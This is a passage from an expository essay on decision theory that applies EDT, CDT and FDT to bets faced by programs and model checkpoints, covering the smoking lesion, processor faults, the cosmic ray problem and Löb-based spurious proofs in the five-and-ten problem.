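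This reply seems correct about which world is more believable, but the critic asked which world is useful. The agent wants to know what payoff it would get by going right here, and it can't learn that from a believable world with different payoffs. Proponents admit that the theory is unfinished and that it has a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an act as a sign of what kind of agent one is. They still think it is more promising than a theory of logical counterfactuals, because no contradiction prevents them from completing it.

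The same problem can arise with two checkpoints. Suppose the program can take $10 or $5. Checkpoint A takes $10, checkpoint B takes $5, and the referee adds $100 whenever the program is running B. If the agent lets the checkpoint vary with its choice, it compares $10 with $105 and takes the $5. But the referee pays the bonus for the checkpoint, not the choice, so taking $5 looks like giving up $5 for nothing. Anyone who thinks so should also be suspicious of Bet 2, because in the original bet the truth of P is worth $11 whichever bet the agent holds, and Bet 1 always pays $9 more than Bet 2.

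### Reasoning from impossible suppositions

An agent that holds its file fixed needs some way to reason about what would happen if A returned something it doesn't return. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles. Kocurek, who himself favors CDT, argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than people think, and that they are manageable when it does.

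His first point is about the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm", which can be read in two ways, like "the number of planets". If we suppose that the number of planets is seven, we could mean that the number eight is seven, which is impossible, or that there are only seven planets, which is easy to imagine. Philosophers call the first reading *de re*, where the phrase refers to one particular thing, and the second *de dicto*, where it refers to whatever fits the description.

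Yudkowsky and Soares use the *de re* interpretation, on which the agent supposes that one particular function had a different output. On the *de dicto* interpretation, the agent supposes that whatever algorithm it runs had a different output. The agent could have run a different algorithm, so this supposition is possible. Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* interpretation still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

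The two interpretations can come apart only if the agent is unsure that it would still be running the same function. Let δ be the function that the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ be whatever function it uses in the situation it is imagining. Write Pr(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y. Given some modest assumptions, the interpretations agree if, for each act a,

Pr(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ recommends a) = Pr(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ recommends a) = 1

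Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. People rarely meet it because they don't know which function describes their decisions, but a program that has read its own source code might meet it.

The agent in the checkpoint bet doesn't meet this condition. If it supposes that its algorithm returned Bet 2, it should conclude that the algorithm is B's, which may not be the one it runs. So the *de dicto* interpretation is available, and it favors Bet 2 as long as A and B are the only candidates. An agent that has read its own hash is in a different position, but it also knows whether P is true.

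When Counterfactual Robustness does hold, FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles, and Kocurek lists three kinds. Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to the possible ones and consider the ones most like ours. Grounding accounts extend causal diagrams with nodes for mathematical facts. Counterconventional accounts reinterpret the words of the supposition so that it comes out true.

Schwarz also worries that impossible suppositions might break the rules of probability. If we suppose that a statement and its negation are both true, each seems to get probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers by distinguishing two uses of "not". The agent's "not" can behave strangely inside the supposition, while the theorist describing the agent uses the ordinary one. For the theorist, the agent's "not X" is just another sentence, whose probability doesn't have to be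 one minus that of X.

These accounts make the calculation possible, but they don't all determine what happens to the hash. On a grounding account, the diagram has one arrow from the weights to the hash and another from the weights to the output. Changing the output doesn't change the hash, so the agent takes Bet 1. On a counterconventional account, the result depends on which words we reinterpret. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post, shows that there can be many ways to interpret even the false statement that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Addition might have an exception for those two numbers, the plus sign might stand for another operation, or "1048" might name a different number. Similarly, "A returned Bet 2" might mean that A has an exception for this offer or that "A" names another file. Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. In the checkpoint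 bet, that means deciding whether the hash changes, which is the question we started with.

He also suggests that AI systems could learn which similarity orderings or diagrams earn the most across typical scenarios. This would replace a philosophical question with a practical one, but the designer would still have to choose the scenarios.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem, which goes back to Skyrms in 1980, has nearly the same structure as the checkpoint bet. A lesion (in some versions a gene) causes both smoking and cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Under EDT, if smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, smoking has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining has one of $990,000. Under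 CDT, the expected value of smoking is $1,000 higher than that of refraining, whatever the probability of the lesion.

To apply FDT, they treat the lesion as determining which of two decision functions the agent runs. One function belongs to someone who likes smoking, and the other to someone who values it at −$1. The agent can't tell which it is running. Let p be the probability of the lesion, and q the probability that the function without the taste for smoking would smoke anyway. An agent with the lesion then calculates

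Smoke: p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000. This function controls the agent's act with probability p, and its output matters only if it does. The output doesn't affect whether the agent has the lesion.

We can treat the checkpoints the same way. If the agent is running B, it compares the possible outputs of B's function, assuming that A would take Bet 1. Returning Bet 1 is worth ½ × $10 + ½ × (−$1) = $4.50, and returning Bet 2 is worth ½ × $1 + ½ × (−$1) = $0. If it is running A, returning Bet 1 is worth $0 and returning Bet 2 is worth −$4.50. These totals differ from CDT's because changing one file's output affects only the runs of that file. But Bet 1 is better in both cases, so FDT as its inventors apply it gives the same recommendation as CDT.

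One difference between the lesion and the hash is that the lesion comes before the agent's decision function, while the referee computes the hash from the file that contains the function. An agent that uses the *de dicto* interpretation and holds fixed everything that happened before the referee loaded the file therefore lets the hash vary and takes Bet 2. If the bet is instead on how the coin landed, the agent holds the toss fixed, because it came before the loading, and takes Bet 1. Yet the statements about the hash and the coin are true in exactly the same runs, so it seems odd that the agent's choice should depend on which one the bookmaker writes down. Proponents of policy-dependent source code avoid this result by letting a different program imply a different toss, and EDT also avoids it.

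Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers stop using it. The problem requires the agent to be ignorant of its own desires. It also requires smoking to be correlated with the lesion, which is impossible if everyone follows EDT, because then nobody smokes. An EDT agent would have to live among people who follow some other theory and not know it.

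*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, another blog post, uses robots to try to repair the problem. Half of them gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the others lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Each destroyed robot loses 100 units. Each robot calculates what to do from its own utility function, but its beliefs contain no information about which function that is, and it can't watch itself calculate. The robots follow EDT, except that they occasionally try an act at random.

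Smoking only at random isn't stable for smoke-lovers, because smoking would then be no evidence of being on the list, and they would all start to smoke. Smoking freely isn't stable either, because smoking would then be strong evidence of being on the list. They settle at 1.5 times the other robots' rate, at which 60% of the smokers are smoke-lovers. Smoking is then worth 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 to a smoke-lover, and abstaining is worth about −0.5 × 100 = −50. Smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke, although abstaining doesn't protect them. Under CDT, they would smoke and be 10 units better off.

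A commenter on the post replies that the same ignorance can hurt CDT. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is going to kill and −90 to one that he isn't. The other robots lose 100 by smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and thinks it has an even chance of being a smoke-lover values smoking at ½ × 10 − ½ × 90 = −40, so it abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will kill it and smoking is worth 10. It smokes and gets the 10. The commenter attributes both examples to the robot considering the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover but valuing that possibility as a smoke-lover would. The checkpoint bet doesn't have this flaw, because A and B both just want money.

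The bet still relies on the agent being unable to observe how it chooses. The "tickle defense" of EDT, the reply that a smoker already feels the craving, has a counterpart here. If B follows EDT and A follows CDT, B might notice that it is calculating with conditional probabilities. It would then know that it is running B and that P is true, so it would take Bet 1 for $10 instead of Bet 2 for $1, and it would no longer be true that B returns Bet 2.

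Critics have used models of step-by-step deliberation to argue that introspection doesn't generally remove the correlation. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that introspection does remove it in some of these models, and that those models reflect a better understanding of rational deliberation. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* floats the related idea that CDT and EDT would agree for an agent that could take account of every input to its own decision. In the checkpoint bet, the referee could make the two theories agree by telling the agent the registered hash. Bet 1 would then be $9 better under both.

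### When both checkpoints reason alike

Even without introspection, the disagreement depends on A and B choosing differently. Suppose the company trained A and B to follow the same decision rule, and both have the same beliefs about the offer. They then make the same choice, apart from random errors, which we can assume are equally common in both, so taking Bet 2 is no evidence that the agent is running B. An EDT agent that knows this gives P a credence of one half whichever bet it takes, values Bet 1 at $4.50 and Bet 2 at −$4.50, and takes Bet 1.

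The average winnings over many coin tosses depend on how each file chooses:

| | Coin picks A | Coin picks B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes Bet 1, B takes Bet 2 | −$1 | +$1 | $0 |
| Both take Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 | +$4.50 |
| Both take Bet 2 | −$10 | +$1 | −$4.50 |

A designer who writes both files before anyone publishes their hashes should therefore make both of them take Bet 1. The coin determines whether P is true, and the designer can't influence it. In the sealed bet, the designer should instead build a program that takes Bet 2, because P is true only if the program does so. As an EDT agent can point out, with the original pair of files, the runs that take Bet 2 win money and the runs that take Bet 1 lose it. But this compares runs of different files, and the designer needs to compare different ways of writing the same file.

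The referee also has less freedom over what to write in the offer. Suppose both files follow EDT and the referee writes that A returns Bet 1 and B returns Bet 2. If the files believe this, they both take Bet 2, which makes the statement false and loses an average of $4.50. If the referee writes that both return Bet 2 and the files believe it, they both take Bet 1, so that statement is false too. If the referee writes that both return Bet 1 and the files believe it, they both do, and the statement is true. A referee who tests the finished offer on both files would discover a false statement before anyone placed a bet.

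Real checkpoints might make the same choice on some runs and different choices on others. Suppose A takes Bet 1 with probability k, B takes Bet 2 with the same probability, and the agent knows this. Its credence in P is then k if it takes Bet 2 and 1 − k if it takes Bet 1. EDT recommends Bet 2 only if k is greater than 10/11, the same threshold as for rerun agreement. At k = 0.9, the agent therefore takes Bet 1, even though its choice is still good evidence of which file it is running.

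## A bet on whether the machine follows its rules

The bets so far concerned files and logs, and most of the arguments assumed that the machine follows its specification. An agent can also bet on whether it does. The philosophical model for this bet is another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Laws, in which someone has to say whether a deterministic theory of physics is true.

Elga (2021) gives a simple version in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. Your evidence makes D more likely than not. You affirm D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, and you are certain that your choice has no causal influence on D or on the distant past. It seems obvious that you should affirm D, whatever decision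 theory you hold.

### Why counterfactual causal decision theory favors denial

The counterfactual version of CDT gives the opposite advice. Under David Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, the nearest situation in which you act differently has the same past but includes a "small miracle", a tiny violation of the laws like the one in the sealed bet. Suppose D is true and you raise your hand. If you had kept it down, a small miracle would have occurred, so D, which allows no exceptions, would have been false.

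We can now compare the two answers case by case:

- **D is true and you affirm it.** You are right. If you had denied D, a small miracle would have made D false, so you would have been right then too.
- **D is true and you deny it.** You are wrong. If you had affirmed D, a small miracle would have made it false, so you would still have been wrong.
- **D is false.** In nearly all such cases D would have been false whatever you did, so denying it is right and affirming it is wrong.

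The answers tie if D is true, and denial is better if D is false, so someone who is 99.9% sure of D should deny it. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that she would struggle to explain this to a colleague. She would have to say that she believes D, but that D would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no way of being right.

McNamara takes a similar example from the philosopher Cian Dorr, in which Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, Frank would have spent his career defending something false.

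The simpler CDT formula, which weights each state by the agent's plain credence in it, avoids this problem. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* points out that if the states are "D is true" and "D is false", affirming D is worth Cr(D) and denying it is worth 1 − Cr(D), so you should bet on whichever state you think more likely. Lewis's rule holds the past fixed but lets the laws change, even though nobody thinks we control them, so the two formulas agree about the past and disagree about the laws.

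Dorr instead keeps the laws fixed and lets the past differ in microscopic details. CDT then recommends affirming D, but it has the same problem with bets on the past. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* describes a scientist who is convinced of determinism and has strong evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. On Dorr's account, that state might not have occurred if she had answered differently, so CDT permits her to deny what she firmly believes.

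*Fixing the Past and the Laws* considers the bet on the laws a more serious challenge to CDT than the bet on the past. A defender of CDT can accept its unpopular verdict in the bet on the past and point to Newcomb's problem, but it is much harder to accept that a scientist should deny her best-supported theory.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga's second case has the same D and the same two acts, but different prizes. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You get the usual sums from Newcomb's problem, $1,000,000 if H is true and another $1,000 if you keep your hand down. Nothing you do now affects what the world was like in 1900, so the argument for taking both boxes is also an argument for keeping your hand down.

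A defender of CDT would naturally want to raise her hand in the first case and keep it down in the second. Elga proves that no "suppositional" decision theory can recommend both choices. Such a theory evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it, adjusting the probabilities accordingly, and averaging the values of the outcomes. EDT and the usual versions of CDT all do this and differ only in how they adjust the probabilities.

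The table shows the adjusted probabilities of the four combinations of H and D:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together entail that you raise your hand, while not-H and D together entail that you keep it down.

In the first case, raising your hand is right with probability a, and keeping it down is right with probability d + f. A theory can recommend affirming D only if a is greater than d + f. In the second case, the theory has to recommend keeping your hand down however small the $1,000 prize is compared with the $1,000,000. It can do this only if supposing that you keep your hand down doesn't make H less likely, which means d must be at least a + b. But then d + f is at least a, which contradicts the first requirement.

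Elga also shows that no such theory can treat both H and D as unaffected by your act if you think D more likely than not. Suppose your credence in D is 0.9. If it stays at 0.9 whichever act you suppose, a and e are both 0.9. The probability of H is then at least 0.9 in the first row. It must be the same in the second row, so d is at least 0.9. But then d and e add up to at least 1.8, and the probabilities in a row can't total more than 1.

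Elga, who favors CDT, thinks each way out has its costs and admits that he would rather not have to choose.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to spare him the choice. She treats the laws as a predictor, since D and the past together amount to a forecast of your act, and argues that your credences about the forecast may change while you deliberate. In one of her examples, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you are 75% confident that she expected you to stay, the expected value under CDT is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. But as you ride towards Secaucus, you become more confident that she foresaw the trip, and going starts to look better.

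According to Fusco, Elga's proof shows only that no single set of credences supports both desired choices. You may start with the same credences in his two cases, but the prizes can lead you to different credences by the time you act. If someone offers both bets on a single raising of the hand, you face a new problem in which the prizes add up. Keeping your hand down is then better in every case only if the $1,000 exceeds the prize for being right about D.

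The reply doesn't seem to remove the contradiction. Fusco agrees that in the second case CDT favors keeping your hand down whatever credences you have about your own act. This includes the credences you would end up with in the first case. If those credences also support raising your hand in the first case, a single set of credences supports both choices, which the proof rules out. So changing your credences is not enough, and the theory also has to change what it holds fixed when you suppose a different act.

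### From laws of nature to a processor's specification

For a program, D becomes the statement that the processor followed its specification at every step of this run. As in the sealed bet, the machine's rules and the snapshot replace the laws and the past. The referee knows the snapshot and can work out which answer it yields. The program answers "affirm" or "deny" and gets $1 if it is right.

To settle the bet, the referee records the run's intermediate results in a trace and recomputes each step on other machines. A mismatch reveals a fault. Rounding differences on busy servers don't count as faults, because the machine's rules allow them. The trace therefore also has to record the order in which the processor added the numbers.

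Some faults change the answer, and others, such as a flipped bit in memory that the program never reads, leave it alone. Leaving those harmless faults aside for the moment, there are four possibilities:

| Snapshot yields | Fault | Answer given | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm | None | Affirm | $1 |
| Affirm | Flips the answer | Deny | $1 |
| Deny | None | Deny | $0 |
| Deny | Flips the answer | Affirm | $0 |

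A program built to bet that it follows its rules wins even if a fault makes it bet the other way, because the fault also makes that bet correct. A program built to bet that it doesn't follow its rules loses whether or not a fault changes its bet.

Lewis's rule keeps the past fixed, and here that past is the snapshot. If the snapshot yields "affirm" and the machine works, the program could have denied D only through a fault, and the denial would then have been correct. If a fault did occur, then without it the program would have affirmed D, correctly. The two answers therefore tie whenever the snapshot yields "affirm", and they tie at $0 whenever it yields "deny".

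The possibility of a harmless fault breaks the tie. If one has occurred, D is false whatever the program answers, so denying wins $1 and affirming wins nothing. If the program's credence in a harmless fault is one in 100,000, denying has an expected value a thousandth of a cent higher than affirming under counterfactual CDT. The program therefore denies D, and nearly always gets nothing when it could have had $1.

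In the translated case, imagining a different answer doesn't require a miracle, because a fault breaks no law of nature. Operators can also estimate how often faults happen, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for how often the laws of nature fail. For silent data corruption, in which a processor produces a wrong result without reporting an error, they can do this by repeatedly running computations with known answers. Some chips fail more often than others, so the relevant rate is that of the machine that runs the bet.

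Dorr's rule also probably no longer helps CDT. It keeps the laws of nature fixed and lets the past differ in microscopic details, such as the path of a stray particle. Sending the particle into the processor seems a smaller change to the past than rewriting a sealed file. So on Dorr's account too, if the program had answered differently, it would have been because of a fault.

The logical difficulty remains, because no possible run has the same snapshot, a processor that follows its rules, and a different answer.

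### The cosmic ray problem

An EDT agent asks how likely a fault is, given each answer. Let g be its credence that its snapshot yields "affirm", and let q be the probability that a fault flips the answer. The agent denies D if the snapshot yields "affirm" and a fault flips it, which has probability gq, or if the snapshot yields "deny" and no fault flips it, which has probability (1 − g)(1 − q). Therefore

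P(fault | deny) = gq / (gq + (1 − g)(1 − q))

At g = 0.5, this equals q, so denying D tells the agent nothing about faults. At g = 1 − q, it equals one half. For illustration, suppose q is one in a million:

| g, credence that the snapshot yields "affirm" | Probability of a fault, given "deny" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9999 | About 1% |
| 0.999999 | 50% |
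| 0.99999999 | About 99% |

The more certain the agent is that it will affirm D, the more it would take a denial as a sign that something had gone wrong.

This does no harm as long as both correct answers pay $1. Even at g = 1 − q, affirming is almost certain to be right and denying has only an even chance, so the EDT agent affirms D and gets $1.

But suppose a correct denial pays $10. At g = 1 − q, denying is worth ½ × $10 = $5 and affirming is still worth about $1, so the agent denies D. The reasoning in its snapshot led to this denial without any fault, so the denial is wrong and the agent gets nothing. The agent treated denial as evidence of a fault, but a denial that results from that reasoning is not evidence of one.

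With these prizes, the agent makes the mistake of preferring to deny D only if it thinks the chance that its snapshot yields "deny" is below about nine in a million. An agent that anticipates its own reasoning will lower g, which makes affirming look better again. It can then go back and forth, like the agent that keeps reconsidering Simone's bet.

People on AI alignment forums call this the cosmic ray problem, after the particles that can flip a bit in a computer's memory. It can also stop an agent from doing something harmless. Suppose a program can turn left for nothing or right for $10, and a fault that flips its choice costs $1,000 in repairs. If its credence that its snapshot yields "left" is 1 − q, turning right would mean an even chance of a fault, so EDT values it at $10 − $500 = −$490. The program therefore turns left. Each left turn makes it surer that it is a program that turns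 left, so it may do so every time and never find out that turning right was safe.

One remedy is to have the program use its seed to turn right at random once in every thousand runs. A right turn is then much more likely to be a random choice than a fault, so the probability of a fault given a right turn falls to about 0.1%. The expected cost of repairs falls to about $1, and the value of turning right rises to about $9. The remedy does little harm here, but it would be a bad idea where a single wrong act does great damage.

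Counterfactual CDT does worse on this problem than EDT. It holds the snapshot fixed, so a program that in fact turns left would have turned right only through a fault, and would have had to pay for repairs. If g is now the program's credence that its snapshot yields "left", turning right is worth 10 − 1,000g dollars and turning left is worth −1,000(1 − g). The program therefore turns left whenever g is above 0.505. CDT with plain credences avoids the problem because it assigns a fault the same probability for both turns, which makes turning right worth $10 more.

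### What functional decision theory holds fixed

An FDT agent supposes that the function f returned a different answer and that the physical machine carried out that different computation. The fault rate doesn't depend on what f returns, so the agent holds it fixed.

If f returns "affirm", the program gets $1 when the machine works. When a fault flips the answer, the program correctly denies D and gets the $10 prize. If f returns "deny", the program gets nothing in either case. The FDT agent therefore affirms D, whatever g is. In the other example, it turns right because that pays $10 more and leaves the chance of repairs unchanged.

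The table compares the theories on the $10 version, with q at one in a million, g at 1 − q and harmless faults left out:

| Theory | Value of affirming | Value of denying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's small miracles | About $1 | About $10 | Deny |
| CDT with plain credences | About $1 | $0.00001 | Affirm |
| EDT | About $1 | $5 | Deny |
| FDT | About $1 | $0 | Affirm |

The dispute over how FDT should treat the agent's code makes no difference to this bet. If the agent supposes, as in the checkpoint bet, that it was running a different file, that file would have run on the same reliable machine. D would still have been true, so affirming it is again the better choice.

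A fault may also occur while the program is still reasoning. The run then no longer computes f, and the program may be unable to detect this. A designer can use FDT to choose which function to install, but FDT is of little use once a run has departed from that function. A designer worried about such runs would do better to add error checks than to change the decision theory.

*Decision-making under determinism* describes a harder bet, in which the agent affirms or denies a single statement about both the laws and the past. For a program, the statement is that the snapshot yields "affirm" and the machine followed its rules. If both parts are true, the program affirms, so a program that denies the statement can't be wrong. EDT therefore recommends denial, even to an agent with excellent evidence for both parts. The blog post describes this as counterintuitive and presents it as a reason not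 to evaluate acts by considering possible situations in which the agent performs them.

The problem looks less serious when measured in dollars. If each correct answer pays $1, a program built to deny the statement and one built to affirm it both win almost every time. The first loses only if a fault makes it affirm the statement, and the second loses only if a fault occurs without changing its answer.

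### What the revised accounts would tell the program

Several philosophers have tried to revise CDT, or the counterfactuals it uses, so that it recommends affirming a well-supported theory.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* offers two solutions. One is to allow impossible situations in which the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are the same. These situations should contain as few other impossibilities as possible. The program would imagine that the same snapshot, on a processor that follows its rules, produced the other answer. D is still true in that situation, so denying it would be wrong. The program should therefore affirm D if its credence in D is more than one half.

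The other solution still uses possible situations but reads D as a claim about the actual world, as Ahmed did with "the laws of the actual world". The program would be betting on whether the run that actually takes place follows the specification, and an imagined fault in some other run wouldn't count. If the bookmaker insists on the other reading, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests that the agent isn't facing a genuine decision, so CDT doesn't recommend any option. This is awkward for a program because it has to return an output.

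The advice changes if someone tells the agent what D determines. Suppose a physicist discovers that, if D is true, you will not affirm it. You can then correctly affirm D only by breaking the laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* combines its solutions with a rule to ignore outcomes the agent knows are unlawful, so it recommends denial. Similarly, if the program learns that its snapshot yields "deny", it knows that it could affirm D only through a fault, and that it would then be wrong.

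Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers a bet even closer to the program's. You are certain that no miracle ever happens. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's account, *b* always looks $1 better. If you take *a*, you get $10 but would have got $11 from *b*, and if you take *b*, you get $1 but would have got nothing from *a*.

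Gallow replaces Lewis's rule with causal models like those behind FDT's *do* operator, which hold fixed everything that the act doesn't influence. Your choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, so there would have been no miracle whichever bet you took, and you should take *a*. This holds even if a miracle can influence your choice, because supposing a different choice cuts that connection. A fault can likewise influence the program's answer, but the program should still hold the state of the processor fixed and affirm D.

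In return, Gallow gives up a standard principle of reasoning. On Gallow's account, if the program had denied D, its snapshot would have been the same and the processor would have followed its rules. These two facts together entail that the program affirmed D, but we may not conclude that it would have affirmed D if it had denied D.

McNamara keeps the standard logic and argues that context determines what we hold fixed. In his example, you decline to bet on heads in a genuinely random coin toss, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted, although the coin landed only after you declined. McNamara explains that the conversation is about how the coin landed, so in the nearest situation where you accept, it has to land the same way. In the program's bet, the obvious question is whether the processor followed its rules. If we hold that answer fixed, the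 program should affirm D.

Elga mentions a theory of this kind as a possible way out of his dilemma, but warns that it is unclear what to hold fixed when a choice combines both of his cases. A bookmaker could easily write such an offer for a program, with one prize that depends on the snapshot and another that depends on the processor. If the wording determines which question matters, the bookmaker may also be able to steer the program's choice by rewording the offer.

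Kment instead revises the decision rule. His agent follows EDT to the extent that it thinks facts unaffected by the decision determine its act, and CDT otherwise. He also rejects Dorr's rule as a complete remedy. One can design a bet on which laws, combined with the actual past, would make you keep your arm down, and CDT with Dorr's rule picks the losing side.

For the program, the unaffected facts presumably include the snapshot and any fault that occurs before it settles on an answer. Together these facts determine the answer, so Kment's rule gives nearly all the weight to EDT. With equal prizes, the program affirms D. But if a correct denial pays $10 and the program is sure enough that it will affirm, the rule, like EDT, seems to recommend denial, and the program gets nothing.

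## A bettor that can read and run its own code

In the bets so far, the agent had to estimate what its snapshot outputs. A program with access to its own snapshot could, it seems, just run it before answering the offer of the sealed bet, see which bet comes out, and so find out whether P is true.

### Why the program cannot run itself first

The plan fails because the snapshot contains the plan. If the program's first instruction is to run its snapshot and wait for the answer, the copy begins with the same instruction, so it starts another copy and waits too. This repeats without end, and no copy ever compares the bets.

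Cleverer programming won't fix this. Suppose the program finishes after n steps. Reproducing its whole run step by step would take at least n steps, and using the result would take at least one more, so n would have to be at least n + 1. A time limit stops the regress but produces no answer. If the program stops simulating its copy after a million steps, it always stops too early, because the copy first simulates a copy of its own for a million steps and so needs more than a million to finish.

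The program could instead run a version of itself with the first instruction removed, or with a note in the input to skip that instruction. But either change produces a different snapshot, which may choose the other bet.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar limit on memory: an agent that modeled itself in every detail would need a self-model as big as the whole agent. A program can store its own text much more easily, as Kleene's theorem shows, and can sometimes learn its output from that text without simulating the run. If every branch of the code ends in "return Bet 1", a short proof is enough. A program might also become certain of its output from a long record of its past choices.

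### What certainty does to the comparison

An EDT agent that has become certain it will take Bet 1 can't value Bet 2, because its formula would divide by the probability of taking Bet 2, which is zero. If the agent drops acts with zero probability from consideration, its certainty leads it to take Bet 1, which is the only reason the certainty was correct, and it loses $1.

This is hard to avoid in a deterministic setting. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic environment gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will take. Standard probability theory adds to the problem by assigning probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that follows it and knows its own code also knows its own act. Demski and Garrabrant note that real programs can have the same problem,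 even though they don't know every logical truth.

An agent that reasons with logical conditionals avoids division but has a related problem. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Once it is settled that the program takes Bet 1, "if I take Bet 2, I lose $10" and "if I take Bet 2, I win $10" are both true, simply because the program doesn't take Bet 2. Neither helps compare the bets, but a program that proves only the first may act on it.

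Some uncertainty about the hardware makes the division possible again, but it brings back the cosmic ray problem. The uncertainty may not help a proof-based agent, because according to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is 95% sure of its situation can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

### A spurious proof that Bet 2 loses

The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that knows its own code and the rules, reasons without error, and still takes the $5. The same thing can happen in the sealed bet, with Bet 1 in place of the $5 bill.

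The rerun returns whatever the program returns, so Bet 1 always pays −$1 and Bet 2 always pays +$1. The program has its own text and the text of the settlement rules, and it works as follows:

1. For some long, fixed time, it searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I return Bet 1, I get x, and if I return Bet 2, I get y", where x and y are sums from the standard table.
2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns Bet 1.
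3. Otherwise, it returns Bet 2.

The settlement rules give x = −$1 and y = +$1, so one would expect the bettor to return Bet 2. But consider the sentence S: "If I return Bet 1, I get −$1, and if I return Bet 2, I get −$10."

- Suppose that S has a proof that the program can find in time.
- The program then returns Bet 1, since −$1 is more than −$10.
- The rerun also returns Bet 1, so P is false and the program gets −$1. The first half of S is true.
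- The program doesn't return Bet 2, so the second half of S is true for the empty reason.

So if S is provable, S is true. That doesn't yet show that S is provable, and for most sentences we would learn nothing from such a link. To show that S is provable, we need a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) and to stronger systems. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

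The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L, which is "if L is provable, then S is true". L refers to itself by much the same trick that lets a program contain its own text.

- Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then S is true". It can also check the proof of L, so it can prove "L is provable". From these two it can prove S.
- By assumption, if S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
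- The last sentence is L itself, and we have just proved it. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

The argument about the program used only its text and the settlement rules, so it can also be formalized in the proof system. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. If the search is long enough, the program finds this proof, returns Bet 1 and loses $1.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every line of it is valid, and S is true. The program's mistake is using S to judge what Bet 2 would have paid. More reasoning doesn't correct the mistake, because the program can never observe what Bet 2 pays.

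People don't seem to reason this way. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, since she still takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant study the case because it shows that nobody can yet write down what people do when they choose correctly, not because they worry that future machines will be unable to pick up the larger bill.

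### How much depends on the order of the search

The program above is asymmetric because it takes Bet 1 if it finds a particular proof and Bet 2 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program has a similar asymmetry. A more balanced program could search for any proof of what both bets pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better bet. In the simple sealed bet, it would take Bet 2 because the true payoffs can be proved from the settlement rules in a few lines.

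That protection is fragile. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers adding a long computation to the branch of the rules that sets the payoff for the better act. This makes the honest proof longer, since it has to work through the computation, but the spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on that branch. A complicated procedure for settling Bet 2 could therefore lead the program to choose Bet 1, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

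The post's main example is an agent that checks proofs supplied from outside and acts on the valid ones. Someone gives it a valid but spurious proof that the worse act is best, and the agent takes that act. Checking proofs for errors therefore doesn't protect the agent from a malicious supplier. A proof can't be long enough to contain statements about what the agent does on receiving that very proof, which is the same regress that arises in self-simulation. The example avoids the regress by referring to the proof as the output of a certain search program.

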